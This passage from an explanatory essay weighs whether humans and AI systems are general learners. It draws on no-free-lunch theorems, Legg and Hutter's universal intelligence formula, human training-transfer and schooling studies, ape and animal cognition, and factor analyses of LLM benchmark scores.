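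| Functions that fit | Answer for 110 | Answer for 111 | Correct guesses if the learner says 1 and 1 | Correct guesses if the learner says 0 and 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Second | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Third | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Fourth | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Average | | | 1 | 1 |

The natural guess and the perverse one both get one of the two unseen inputs right on average. So does every other prediction rule, because for each unseen input two of the four functions give 1 and two give 0. The same is true for any of the 64 possible sets of six answers, since each leaves four functions possible.

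This is a small case of the no-free-lunch theorem, which the physicist David Wolpert proved in the 1990s. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) summarises the theorem as meaning that every learner is right about unseen cases 50% of the time, on average across all yes/no problems.

The theorem has strange consequences. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, imagines two scientists who have the same set of learning methods and test each one on data held back for the purpose. One scientist then uses the method that predicts best, and the other uses the method that predicts worst. Averaged over all possible functions, they do equally well.

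Goldfeder and colleagues use the theorem to argue that no definition of AGI can sensibly cover everything computable. But the theorem doesn't show that humans in particular are specialised, because over all possible functions, a person, a worm and the best AI system all do no better than a coin toss. Goldfeder and colleagues avoid this problem by limiting their own proposed goal for AI, Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence, to useful tasks. Anyone who wants to call humans general can limit the range of tasks too.

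The argument from finite memory also applies to any brain or machine. A memory of m bits has 2ᵐ possible states, so it can distinguish at most 2ᵐ functions. To have a separate state for every yes/no function on n-bit inputs, it needs 2ⁿ bits, one for each possible input. A brain that could store 10¹⁵ bits would have too few for 50-bit inputs and less than a thousandth of the number needed for 60-bit inputs. Such inputs are tiny by the standards of vision, since an eight-by-eight grid of black and white squares is already 64 bits. A machine with 10²⁰ bits, a hundred thousand times as many, would still have too few for 67-bit inputs.

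LeCun and his co-authors are right that people can represent only a minute fraction of all functions, but the same is true of any machine anyone could build.

### Does the fraction matter?

Almost all of these functions have no pattern. The standard measure of pattern is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given string of data. There are far fewer short programs than long strings, so most strings have no description much shorter than themselves. A bound given by Goldblum and colleagues implies that at most one string in 512 can be shortened by ten or more bits. To know a typical function on 60-bit inputs, you would need a list of all its answers, more than a billion billion of them.

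The answers a learner has seen from such a function give no information about the others, so failing to learn it is hardly a blind spot.

The world seems to be much more orderly than this. Goldblum and colleagues used trained neural networks to compress the answers in various real data sets, and most shrank to well below the size that random answers would have required. They also rearranged tables of data, such as records of airline delays, as pictures and gave them to a type of network designed for recognising images. The network learned to predict well even though the tables had no spatial structure. The language model GPT-3 strongly favoured simple number sequences over complicated ones, and even untrained language models with random settings favoured simplicity. The researchers conclude that a single learner that favours simple patterns can work in many unrelated fields. They add that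 AI has roughly followed this course, with general designs replacing methods built for one kind of data.

Igel and Toussaint, in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, reach a similar conclusion about search problems, where the aim is to find a function's best value. All search methods do equally well on average over a set of equally likely functions only if the set is "closed under permutation." This means that shuffling which inputs get which values, for any function in the set, always produces a function that is also in the set. Practical problems are unlikely to meet this condition. For example, randomly shuffling the heights on a map of the Alps would not produce a realistic map of another mountain range.

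Wolpert would not accept this as a complete answer. He agrees that the theorem doesn't imply that all functions are equally likely in real life, but he points out that unequal likelihoods don't make any particular method good. A method does well when it matches the problems it is used on, and someone has to argue for that match. Goldblum and colleagues try to show one by finding a preference for simplicity in both the data and the learners, but their data sets are ones that people thought worth collecting.

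LeCun has a more radical version of that worry. In the interview he compares our view of the world with a physicist's description of a gas. The physicist can measure pressure, volume and temperature, but the full state of the gas includes the position and motion of every molecule. We call what we don't know about that state entropy. LeCun suggests that the molecules' motion could have strong structure that we aren't wired to perceive.

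It's hard to rule out that some structure is undetectable to people, because people couldn't find an example of it themselves. But the history of science is some evidence that our thinking isn't as limited as our senses, which are clearly specialised. People can't see radio waves or hear the calls of most bats, but they discovered both.

Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that a learner that spreads finite energy over infinitely many tasks has, in the limit, none for each. This assumes that every task has to be learned separately, but a child who learns to add can do infinitely many different sums without dividing any effort between them. The argument does work for tasks that have little in common, and they cite evidence that training one network on competing tasks can make it worse at each. A specialist will often beat a generalist with the same resources, which is a reason to build specialists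 but doesn't show that there are no generalists.

### What universality adds

Hassabis's argument relies on universal Turing machines. An ordinary Turing machine follows a fixed table of rules. To add one to a row of strokes on its tape, for example, it needs two rules. If the square it is reading contains a stroke, it moves one square to the right; if the square is blank, it writes a stroke and stops. A different task would need a different table. A universal machine can do these different tasks without changing its own table, because its tape contains another machine's table as well as the data, and it looks up each rule and carries it out.

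With a pencil and unlimited paper, time and patience, anyone who can follow simple rules can carry out any program that a computer can. A brain on its own is not strictly universal in this sense, because its memory is finite, and neither is a laptop. This is presumably why Hassabis said "approximate."

This makes universality rather easy to attain. Suppose a chess program needs a billion steps to choose a move. At one step per second, without sleep, a person would take almost 32 years to do the same calculation by hand. In the Turing machine sense, then, Carlsen can already play as well as the program, and so can a ten-year-old who is able to follow the steps. This doesn't answer LeCun, whose complaint was about speed and memory.

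Kenny Easwaran's objection about the slowness of universal machines applies here. In the same comment at Daily Nous, Easwaran adds that a universal machine could be much less intelligent than the machine it imitates, especially if the intelligence is in the code for that machine. When the ten-year-old works through a chess program with a pencil, the skill at chess comes from whoever wrote the program, and the child contributes patience. Easwaran thinks much talk about general intelligence rests on an "illegitimate mixture" of human intelligence and universal computation.

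A second problem with Hassabis's claim is that running any program is easier than *learning* any pattern. Someone who runs a program has been given it, but a learner has to find the pattern from examples, and no computable learner can do this for every computable pattern.

For any learner that a computer could simulate, we can construct a sequence of 0s and 1s that the learner always predicts wrongly. The learner predicts one digit at a time, and each digit is set to the opposite of its prediction. A computer can produce this sequence by simulating the learner and reversing each prediction. The learner is wrong every time, however much time, memory and data it has. Changing its strategy doesn't help, because the simulation includes the change.

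If the brain is approximately a Turing machine, as Hassabis believes, this limit applies to people too, and a human mind could not learn everything computable, even in principle, unless someone were allowed to supply the program. In practice this particular limit is not very worrying, because the sequence that defeats a learner comes from a program that contains a copy of the learner. For a person, meeting that sequence would be like playing a guessing game against an opponent who has a perfect simulation of the person's brain.

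### Legg and Hutter's formula

Universality in Turing's sense is all or nothing. Legg and Hutter wanted a measure that comes in degrees, and in *Universal Intelligence* (2007) they turned their informal definition, the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

The Greek letter π stands for the agent, which could be a person, an animal or a program. All that matters about it is how it chooses its next action, given everything that has happened so far. The letter μ stands for an environment, which responds to each action with an observation and a reward. One of their examples is a game in which the player guesses how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed, and wins a dollar for a correct guess. If the coins are fair, the best guess is always one head. If they are heavily biased, a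 good player will notice after a while and guess differently.

V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment. Legg and Hutter require the total to be no more than 1, so that the sum stays finite. E is the set of all environments that meet this condition and that a computer could simulate.

K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The environment's weight is 2^(−K(μ)), so each extra bit of complexity halves it. Υ(π), the agent's universal intelligence, is the weighted sum of its rewards.

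Suppose one agent gets the full reward of 1 in a single environment with a complexity of 20 bits, and nothing anywhere else. Its score is 2⁻²⁰, about one millionth. Another agent gets only half the reward in a single environment with a complexity of 5 bits. Its score is ½ × 2⁻⁵, or one sixty-fourth, which is more than 16,000 times as high. Legg and Hutter likewise rank IBM's chess computer Deep Blue below a crude program that keeps a record of which actions have led to rewards, because the program does a little better than chance in a great many simple environments, while Deep Blue can only play chess.

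They favour simple environments because they think intelligent agents should prefer simple explanations. In an intelligence test, the next number after 2, 4, 6, 8 is 10. But the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 for k = 1 to 4, and then gives 58. The four numbers don't rule out 58, just as the six answers didn't rule out any of the four functions. The test counts 10 as correct because the rule that produces it is simpler.

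This also explains why the no-free-lunch theorem doesn't apply, since the theorem gives every problem the same weight and the formula does not. Legg and Hutter can therefore describe a best possible agent, called AIXI, which works out the best action by considering every computable environment it might be in. It eventually performs as well as possible in any environment where a general agent could. But AIXI is not computable, which is how it escapes the argument about reversed predictions. Nobody can compute K exactly either, so the measure is "not suitable for evaluating real-world agents directly," as *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) states.

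Nobody knows how people would score. Legg and Hutter expected them to do well in extremely simple environments but were unsure about more complex ones. They noted that much of the brain processes information from the senses "and thus is quite specialised," and that people might not score much higher than some machine learning programs. This is close to LeCun's view. Legg later co-founded DeepMind with Hassabis.

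The formula has a more serious weakness, because the length of a program depends on the computer that runs it. Legg and Hutter answer that changing the computer adds at most a fixed number of bits, enough for a program that translates between the two, and that this number is small for reasonable computers. But the formula uses complexity as an exponent, so a translation of only 100 bits can change an environment's weight by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) shows that the right choice of computer can make any single environment almost entirely determine an agent's score. If that environment were chess, Deep Blue would be rated highly intelligent.

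Easwaran raises a related objection. Legg and Hutter's best agent is best on average for one particular way of weighting problems. Some philosophers think one weighting is objectively correct, but Easwaran doubts that anything could be a universal intelligence in this sense if none is.

Goldfeder and colleagues reject the definition for a different reason. They argue that no finite system could be strong in every computable environment. This objection is weaker than it looks, because an agent can get a high score without being strong in complex environments. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) criticises the formula for giving those environments so little weight. Almost all environments have a complexity of more than 100 bits, but an agent's score depends almost entirely on the simpler ones.

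### Playing chess and inventing it

Hassabis answered the chess example separately. He granted that Carlsen's play may fall short of the best possible because memory and thinking time are limited, but found it "amazing that humans could have invented chess in the first place," along with science and the Boeing 747, using brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

The human ability to play chess is weak evidence that a human mind could in principle learn anything. People developed chess over centuries for other people to play, and a game that suited nobody's mind would have died out. The ability to design a 747 is much better evidence, since nobody chose the laws of aerodynamics to suit human minds.

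Goldfeder and colleagues say that people adapt extremely well "within the range of tasks that we evolved to address," but it is unclear whether that range includes designing aircraft, which no hunter-gatherer did. If it does not, people can adapt beyond the range. If it does, the range seems to include whatever people turn out to be able to do, and it is hard to see what could count against the claim. Goldfeder and colleagues could reply that engineers use older abilities, such as planning and spatial reasoning, for a new purpose. That is probably true, but abilities that work for both hunting and aircraft design are general in a fairly ordinary sense of the word.

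But no single person could have designed a 747. Designing it took a large organisation and a great deal of inherited knowledge, so the plane is evidence of what people can do together, and only indirectly of what one mind can do. Inventions also don't support the stronger claim that people could learn anything, because a list of human achievements, however long, can't include the problems that nobody has been able to think of.

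In a LinkedIn post reported in The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity "in the foothills of the singularity"*, LeCun argued that people show intelligence when they solve a new problem without prior training, and that accumulated knowledge and learned skills are not enough. Legg and Hutter had made much the same point about chess. If the rules changed, they wrote, Garry Kasparov would still be a formidable player, while Deep Blue would be useless until people reprogrammed it. Kasparov could have this general ability to learn even though there are infinitely many functions that no human will ever learn.

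## How widely do people actually learn, compared with other animals?

In May 1978 a student with average abilities, known as SF, began practicing a memory task in a laboratory at Carnegie-Mellon University. An experimenter read out random digits at one per second, and SF tried to repeat them in order. At first he could repeat about seven, like most people. After more than 230 hours of practice he could repeat 79, as Ericsson, Chase and Faloon reported in *Acquisition of a Memory Skill* (1980). Psychologists had regarded the number of digits a person can repeat as one of the most stable limits on human thought, and some had proposed it as a measure of intelligence.

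SF's memory for other things did not improve. Three months into his training with digits, his span for consonants was about six.

SF was a good long-distance runner. On the fourth day he said he had reached his limit, and on the fifth he began to turn the digits into running times. For example, 3492 became 3 minutes 49.2 seconds, close to the world record for the mile. Chase and Ericsson (1980), in *Skilled Memory*, tested whether this code explained his performance by giving him sequences that could not be running times. His span fell by about a fifth, even though he found ways round some of the difficulty. When every group of digits could be a running time, his span rose by 27%. The code did not help him remember consonants.

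Expert memory in chess is also specific. A master who sees a position for about five seconds can put nearly all the pieces back, while a novice remembers three or four. When the experimenter arranges the pieces at random, masters and novices do equally badly. *Skill and Working Memory* (Chase and Ericsson, 1982) describes an experiment with go and gomoku, two games that use the same board and stones. People who had learned both games saw the same position twice, rotated and with the colours swapped so that they would not recognise it. When they thought it came from a game of go, they recalled the stones that matter in go almost twice as well as those that matter in gomoku. The advantage reversed when they thought it came from gomoku.

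### Brain training, chess and music

Chess players score about half a standard deviation higher on tests of cognitive ability than people who do not play. This could mean that chess makes people cleverer, or that clever people take up chess. Psychologists investigate by teaching people one skill and testing whether they improve at others, an effect called transfer. Near transfer is improvement at something similar, such as a different memory task after memory training. Far transfer is improvement at something only loosely related, such as mathematics after music lessons.

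Sala and Gobet (2017), in *Does Far Transfer Exist?*, pooled experiments on whether chess, music and working-memory training raise children's scores on cognitive and school tests. Overall, chess instruction raised scores by 0.34 standard deviations, music by 0.16 and working-memory training by 0.12. But many of the experiments compared the trained children with a passive control group, who carried on as usual, and trained children may do better because they are excited by a new activity or expect to improve. An active control group, who take up some other new activity, allows for this. Music raised scores by 0.25 against passive groups but by only 0.03 against active groups, and working-memory training raised them by 0.18 and 0.05 respectively. Memory training did produce near transfer, improving performance on other memory tasks by about 0.45 with either kind of control group.

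Gobet and Sala (2022), in *Cognitive Training*, extended the analysis to adults and to video games, covering 332 samples and 21,968 people. The average far-transfer effect was 0.12 standard deviations. It fell to zero when they included only samples with active control groups and corrected for publication bias, the tendency of journals to publish positive results. The differences between kinds of training were no larger than chance would produce. The evidence on chess is limited because only three samples had an active control group.

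*Near and far transfer in cognitive training* (2019), which first reported these results, calls the failure of trained skills to generalise "an invariant of human cognition." That is too strong. According to *The asymmetry of working memory training transfer*, training in updating, which involves constantly replacing the items held in mind, improved performance outside working memory by 0.12 standard deviations, while training in simply holding more items did nothing. (The difference between the two kinds of training was not quite statistically significant.)

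A randomised trial in schools found larger benefits. Berger, Fehr and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Working-Memory Training on Children's Cognitive and Noncognitive Skills*, built the training into ordinary lessons for children aged six and seven. The children improved at geometry, fluid reasoning and resisting impulses. An earlier version of the paper (Berger, Fehr and colleagues, 2020) reported that the far-transfer effects took 12–13 months to appear in full, and that three to four years later the trained children were about 16 percentage points more likely to enter the academic track of secondary school. One trial can't outweigh hundreds of disappointing samples, but an experimenter who tested the children only at the end of the course would have missed much of the benefit. Mutualism, the theory that abilities help one another grow, would also predict a slow spread from one ability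 to others.

The training studies tested whether a course can *raise* general learning ability, so they don't show that people are narrow learners. SF could presumably have spent his 230 hours learning the violin or Portuguese instead. Someone who has to learn each skill separately can still learn a great many of them, although each takes time. The results do count against the old idea that studying a hard subject such as Latin or chess strengthens the whole mind.

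### Schooling and IQ

School lasts for years and covers many subjects, so it might succeed where short courses fail. The difficulty in finding out is that children with higher IQs tend to stay in education longer anyway. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob (2018), in *How much does education improve intelligence?*, combined 42 data sets, with 615,812 people, that used one of three ways round this problem:

| Comparison | IQ points per extra year | Corrected for publication bias |
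|---|---|---|
| People with different amounts of education, allowing for their earlier test scores | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| People affected and unaffected by a change in compulsory schooling | 2.1 | 1.4 |
| Children born on either side of the cut-off date for starting school | 5.2 | 4.2 |

Norway provides a good example of the second kind of study. In the 1960s the government added two years of compulsory schooling, but municipalities made the change at different times. Researchers could therefore compare the scores of young men from different places on the army's intelligence test. They estimated that each extra year of school raised scores by 3.7 points.

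The largest figures in the table are the least certain, because they depend on assumptions about how children's scores would have risen with age alone. No study of this kind had followed the children into adulthood, whereas in the other two kinds the benefit was still detectable in old age. Schools also do more than teach children the answers to the tests, since in the cut-off studies an extra year added 3.8 points on tests outside school subjects, compared with 6.2 on tests of school subjects.

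It is harder to tell whether schooling raises g or only separate skills. If it raises g, scores should rise in proportion to each test's loading on g, so a test with a loading of 0.8 should gain twice as much as one with a loading of 0.4. Ritchie, Bates and Deary (2015), in *Is Education Associated With Improvements in General Cognitive Ability*, looked for this pattern in 1,091 Scots who had taken an intelligence test at about 11 and took ten tests at about 70. In the model that fitted best, education had no effect on g but directly improved scores on seven of the ten tests, most strongly on one of remembering stories. It had no direct effect on the other three, which were all tests of holding items in mind, such as repeating digits backwards.

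*Schooling substantially improves intelligence* (Judd, Sauce and Klingberg, 2022) is compatible with the Scottish result, although it seems to show the opposite. In 6,567 American children aged 9 to 11, a year of school raised crystallised knowledge by 0.22 standard deviations, fluid reasoning and working memory by 0.14 each, and g by 0.136, or about two IQ points. But the researchers calculated each child's g from the test scores, so it would have risen even if schooling had only improved several separate skills.

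The Scottish study is the better test, but it isn't decisive, because it relied on what people chose or were able to do after age 11, and the models in which education raised g also fitted the data well. In any case, an improvement in seven tests out of ten is fairly broad. None of these studies measured how fast people learned something new. School most obviously helps with that by teaching children to read, which lets them learn from people they have never met.

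### Children, chimpanzees and orangutans

If people are more general learners than other apes, they might do better at every kind of task from an early age. In *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (2007), Herrmann, Call and colleagues gave the same set of tasks to 105 children aged about two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. The physical tasks included tracking a hidden reward, choosing the larger amount of food and using a stick to reach something. The social tasks included following someone's gaze, understanding a pointing finger and copying a solution.

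On the physical tasks, the children and the chimpanzees both averaged about 68%, and the orangutans 59%. On the social tasks, the children averaged about 74% and the apes about half that. The gap was widest in copying, where most of the children could solve a problem after watching someone else do it and most of the apes could not. Herrmann and colleagues concluded that people start out with special skills for learning from others, which give them access to all of their culture's knowledge.

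The primatologist Christophe Boesch objected that the comparison was unfair because the experimenters were the same species as the children but not the apes. This could explain part of the social gap, but it makes the apes' physical scores more impressive. The children were also very young. An adult would easily beat a chimpanzee on the physical tasks too, so the study is evidence about where the human advantage begins rather than how large it becomes.

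In the same year, a young chimpanzee called Ayumu appeared to beat people at a memory task. Inoue and Matsuzawa (2007), in *Working Memory of Numerals in Chimpanzees*, flashed five numerals at random places on a touchscreen and then covered them with white squares. The task was to touch the squares in the order of the numerals they hid. When the numerals were visible for 210 milliseconds, Ayumu got about 80% of trials right and university students about 40%.

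But Ayumu had been practising with numerals for years, and the students had not. Silberberg and Kearns (2009) gave a good deal of practice to two people, who then matched Ayumu's accuracy. Cook and Wilson (2010) trained two students, who then did better than Ayumu. Four people are a small sample, but enough to show that the task is not beyond human memory. Their results are also a small piece of evidence for general learning ability, as are Ayumu's, since evolution prepared neither humans nor chimpanzees for flashing numerals.

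### General intelligence in animals

Some researchers look for general intelligence in other species by testing whether individuals that do well on one task also do well on others. In 2003, Louis Matzel and colleagues gave 56 mice five learning tasks, including finding their way through a maze and learning to avoid a bright light. A single factor accounted for 38% of the variance in their performance. Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik (2017), in *The Evolution of General Intelligence*, reviewed studies of this kind, mostly on rodents and primates, and argued that general intelligence is not unique to people.

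The 38% is less impressive than it sounds, because five tasks would give a leading component of that size if every pair correlated at only 0.225, and one of 20% if none correlated at all. In *How General Is Cognitive Ability in Non-Human Animals?* (2020), Poirier, Kozlovsky and colleagues averaged 555 correlations between pairs of tasks instead of extracting factors. The average was 0.185, which they described as relatively weak support for general intelligence in animals.

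The true correlations could be higher than the measured ones, because a single short test measures an animal's ability unreliably, and unreliable measures correlate less. They could also be lower, because things other than ability can affect scores on several tasks at once. A hungry mouse will do better at every task with a food reward, and a timid one will do worse in every strange cage.

This hardly matters for the comparison with people, because mice would be unable to learn draughts even if Poirier and colleagues had found an average of 0.8.

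Differences between species are more relevant. Reader, Hager and Laland (2011) collected published reports of five kinds of behaviour in 62 primate species: inventing new behaviour, learning from others, using tools, extracting hidden food and deceiving. Species with many reports of one kind tended to have many of the others, and a single factor accounted for about 65% of the variance. This suggests that these abilities evolved together, which would be surprising if each depended on a separate mechanism.

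### A mind full of specialised modules

Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, two founders of evolutionary psychology, compare the mind to a Swiss army knife. They argue that it contains many specialised mechanisms, or modules, each of which evolved to solve a problem that mattered to hunter-gatherers, such as avoiding predators, choosing a mate or spotting cheats. In their view, people are versatile because they have so many modules. They also argue that a learner with no built-in assumptions would have far too many possibilities to consider, which is close to the lesson of the no-free-lunch theorem.

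The theory predicts that people will find the same problem much easier when its content suits a module. Cosmides tested this with a puzzle invented by the psychologist Peter Wason. Four cards show E, K, 4 and 7, and the rule is that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. People have to choose which cards to turn over to find out whether the rule is true. Typically fewer than a quarter of them choose the right cards, E and 7. In one of Cosmides's versions, married men are the ones with tattoos and only they are allowed to eat cassava root, so the rule is that a man who eats cassava root must have a tattoo. Most people correctly check the man eating cassava root and the man without a tattoo.

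Stone, Cosmides and colleagues (2002) found some support for this in R.M., a patient with brain damage. R.M. got 70% of such puzzles right when the rule was about taking precautions against danger, but only 39% when it was about social exchange.

The puzzles are weaker evidence. When Sperber, Cara and Girotto (1995) worded rules so that the exceptions stood out, more than half of people chose correctly, even though the rules had nothing to do with cheating. People may be good at the cassava problem because it is obvious what a violation would look like. The evidence from R.M. comes from one person with extensive injuries.

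A stronger objection is that people learn things no module could have evolved for. Writing is only about 5,000 years old, and for most of that time few people could read, yet nearly any child can now learn. Defenders of modules reply that reading uses older mechanisms for recognising shapes and speech. But people can put such mechanisms to many new uses, as they also do when designing aircraft, so relying on them doesn't make people narrow.

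Goldfeder and colleagues point out that an organism with traits suited to several environments never has the ideal combination for any one of them. People avoid much of this problem by dividing the work. Infants who start out much alike can grow up to be surgeons or plumbers, so nobody has to excel at both.

### A general learner, or a good copier?

The most familiar explanation is that each person is very good at working things out. Klotz, for instance, notes that people have settled deserts, tundra, tropical forests and oceanic islands, and calls this versatility "a direct product of general cognitive flexibility." If so, intelligent adults in an unfamiliar place should be able to work out how to live there.

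The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015) that people usually can't work out how to survive in an unfamiliar place without learning from those who live there. In 1861 the explorers Robert Burke and William Wills ran short of food at Cooper Creek in central Australia, where the Yandruwandha people lived comfortably. The explorers learned to make flour from nardoo, a local fern, but apparently without all the steps the Yandruwandha used. Nardoo contains an enzyme that destroys vitamin B1, and Burke and Wills grew weaker while eating plenty of it, and both died. Their companion John King went to live with the Yandruwandha and survived.

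Burke and Wills were exhausted and had only a few weeks, so their case is not a fair test of what a clever person could discover. Still, hardly anyone would discover the whole process alone, and nobody had to, because people could learn it from others. Henrich argues that people are moderately good at solving problems and extremely good at copying, so each generation can keep the last one's improvements and add a few. A way of preparing food can therefore become better than any one person could have designed, and the people who use it don't need to know why it works.

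Dean, Kendal and colleagues (2012) compared this kind of accumulation in children, chimpanzees and capuchin monkeys. They gave groups of each species a puzzle box with three stages, each of which built on the one before and gave a better reward. After more than 30 hours, one of 33 chimpanzees and none of the capuchins had reached the third stage. In five of the eight groups of children, aged three and four, at least two children reached it within two and a half hours. The children copied one another, explained what to do and gave away some of their rewards, and the children who did this most got furthest. The chimpanzees and capuchins did much less of it.

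Cecilia Heyes, a psychologist at Oxford, thinks culture also supplies much of people's ability to copy one another. In *Cognitive Gadgets* (2018) she argues that children learn to imitate, and to understand other people's thoughts, in much the way they learn to read. In her account, the inborn differences between people and chimpanzees are fairly modest: people are friendlier, pay more attention to one another, and have more powerful versions of the learning and self-control that other animals have.

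Heyes's theory predicts that people who miss the relevant teaching will lack the ability, and some evidence supports this. Deaf children in Nicaragua began to develop a new sign language when schools brought them together around 1980. Pyers and Senghas (2009) found that the first generation of signers, by then adults, had few signs for thinking and knowing and did poorly on tests of whether someone else holds a false belief. Two years later they had learned more of these signs and did better on the tests. The study was small, and being able to discuss beliefs more easily may have helped the signers show an understanding they already had.

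The results from two-year-olds do not settle the disagreement between Heyes and Herrmann. A child of two and a half could be good at copying because of an inborn skill, or because of two and a half years with people who imitate babies and reward them for imitating back.

### Does breadth belong to the person or the culture?

Culture cannot be the whole explanation, because animals that grow up in human culture do not become broad learners. Some inborn difference also has large effects. Allen and Beatrix Gardner raised a chimpanzee called Washoe among people who used sign language. After about four years, Washoe used some 130 signs, while a five-year-old child knows thousands of words.

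A baby adopted from any society can grow up with the language and skills of any other, despite being born with none of them. This is the best evidence that individuals have a general ability to learn. The range of these skills is still limited, because every skill that survives in any culture, including chess, has had to suit human minds.

The range of things an adult can actually do owes much more to culture. A person alone from birth would have no language, arithmetic or trade, and would probably solve fewer kinds of problem than most literate adults. SF worked out his own system for remembering digits, but it relied on numerals, stopwatches and well-known running times such as the mile record, all of which came from other people.

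## Do AI systems have a general factor of their own?

LLMs learn most of what they can do from text that people wrote, and researchers now give them many of the kinds of test that people take. Researchers can therefore ask whether models that do well on one test also do well on others, as Spearman asked about schoolchildren. They use the same method psychologists use to find g, except that each row of the score table is a model instead of a person, and each column is a benchmark instead of a test.

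Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) did the first analysis of this kind, covering 29 models and 27 tasks. They found three factors, which they named comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. The three-factor model fitted the data poorly, as they had expected with so few models. The scores still correlated at 0.56 on average.

In 2024, Ilić and Gignac used a much larger sample in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*. They downloaded scores for 3,862 models from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Many were near-copies of one another, so the researchers kept only 591, partly by discarding models of the same size with similar names. The 12 tests included school mathematics, passages about history, questions on medicine and law, and choosing the most likely continuation of a short scene. All 66 correlations between pairs of tests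 were positive, averaging 0.73, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 for people. A general factor accounted for 65.6% of the variance.

Ilić and Gignac expected to find four broad abilities from CHC theory beneath the general factor: fluid reasoning, quantitative knowledge, specialised knowledge, and reading and writing. That model failed, and they found only one narrower factor, which combined knowledge with reading. The three measures of specialised knowledge correlated at 0.98 or 0.99, so an AI system's score on ethics and law predicted its score on medicine almost perfectly.

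Some of the difference between models and people is technical. A model can answer 10,000 questions without getting tired, so its scores contain less random error, and random error weakens correlations. On the six shortest tests, the average correlation was 0.63. The set also had no tests of spatial ability, memory or speed, which made the tests more alike, and similar tests tend to correlate more. But the verbal tests in standard IQ batteries correlate at only 0.55 to 0.60 in people, so similarity doesn't seem to be the whole explanation.

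Newer and harder benchmarks give much the same result. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) analysed the scores of 156 models on ten benchmarks, in areas including science, programming, contest mathematics, following instructions and reading long documents. A single factor accounted for 75% of the variance. Every benchmark loaded highly on it, from 0.77 for Humanity's Last Exam (very difficult academic questions) to 0.94 for GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions). The researchers see this partly as a fault in the benchmarks, many of which seem to measure the same thing.

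### Has the factor weakened?

Krakauer looked at how the factor has changed over time, using 14 benchmarks and 39 models released between February 2019 and December 2025. Only 42% of the possible scores were available, because early models were never tested on the newer benchmarks and developers stop reporting the older ones. The main analysis therefore used the 19 models with scores on all five of MMLU (multiple-choice questions in many academic subjects), GSM8K (arithmetic word problems), MATH (competition mathematics), HumanEval (writing short programs) and GPQA Diamond. The first component accounted for 90% of the variance in these scores.

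Much of this comes from progress over time. In a group of children aged 5 to 15, vocabulary correlates with shoe size because both increase with age. Similarly, a 2025 model beats a 2023 model at nearly everything. To correct for this, Krakauer fitted a straight line to each benchmark's scores by release date and kept only each model's distance above or below the line. Release date accounted for 47% to 72% of the variance in scores, depending on the benchmark. After the correction, all ten correlations were still positive and averaged 0.71, so the first component accounts for about 1 + 4 × 0.71 = 3.84 of the 5 units of variance, or 77%.

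So progress over time inflates the factor but doesn't create it. Ilić and Gignac's data also support this, since half the models in their initial pool were less than about five months old.

Krakauer then divided the models into four periods and analysed each separately, leaving out GPQA Diamond:

| Period | Models | Average correlation | First component's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
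| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| September 2024 to 2025 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

The last period begins with the first reasoning models, which work through a problem in many steps before answering. In Krakauer's account, the factor peaked at 92% while every lab was taking the same approach of training larger models on more data, and fell to 64% as labs began to specialise and to rely on longer reasoning and tools such as code interpreters.

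The samples are too small to support the figure of 64%. When few models are tested, even unrelated benchmarks correlate by chance. With four models, a typical chance correlation is about 0.58, positive or negative, and four unrelated benchmarks would give a first component that explains roughly 60% of the variance on average. Krakauer acknowledges that four models are too few for a significance test and that the apparent second factor in this period is only suggestive.

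The two middle periods allow a better comparison, with seven models in each and GPQA Diamond included. Between them, the first component fell from 92% to 77%. But the average score rose from 59% to 80%, and models near the top of a benchmark have little room to differ. A narrow range weakens correlations, as it did among Guilford's university students, so the factor could have shrunk only because the benchmarks had become too easy. When Krakauer pooled models from all periods on the four benchmarks, the first component stayed above 90%.

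Krakauer also looked for groups of abilities beneath the general factor. After removing the first component, Krakauer found that competition mathematics correlated with graduate science at 0.59, and arithmetic with programming at 0.53. Most other pairs correlated negatively, including arithmetic and graduate science at −0.80. Krakauer interprets the negative correlations as trade-offs, in which models gain one ability at the expense of another.

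But the method produces negative correlations. All five benchmarks have nearly equal weights here, so removing the first component is almost the same as subtracting each model's own average. Each model's five remaining scores must then add up to about zero, so a model above its average on one benchmark has to be below it on others. With five benchmarks, this forces the average correlation to be about −0.25, and Krakauer found −0.24. The two groups could still be real, since the method doesn't determine which pairs come out positive. But they were not very stable. The correlation between competition mathematics and graduate science was 0.92 in the second period and 0.13 in the third.

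### Why models do well together

A general factor in people could come from a shared ability, from overlapping mental processes, or from outside influences such as nutrition and schooling. Outside influences are much stronger for AI models. Krakauer points out that engineers design each model to improve on earlier ones, that LLMs learn from overlapping collections of internet text, and that labs know the benchmarks and work to raise their scores on them.

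Model size also explains some of the correlation between scores on different tasks. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) analysed models' scores on 19 varied language tasks, such as judging whether an argument is valid and spotting sarcasm. The average correlation between tasks was 0.64, but it fell to 0.48 after Kearns controlled for each model's number of parameters, the values adjusted during training. Kearns also doubts that models form a statistical population, because companies may release only those that do well in internal tests.

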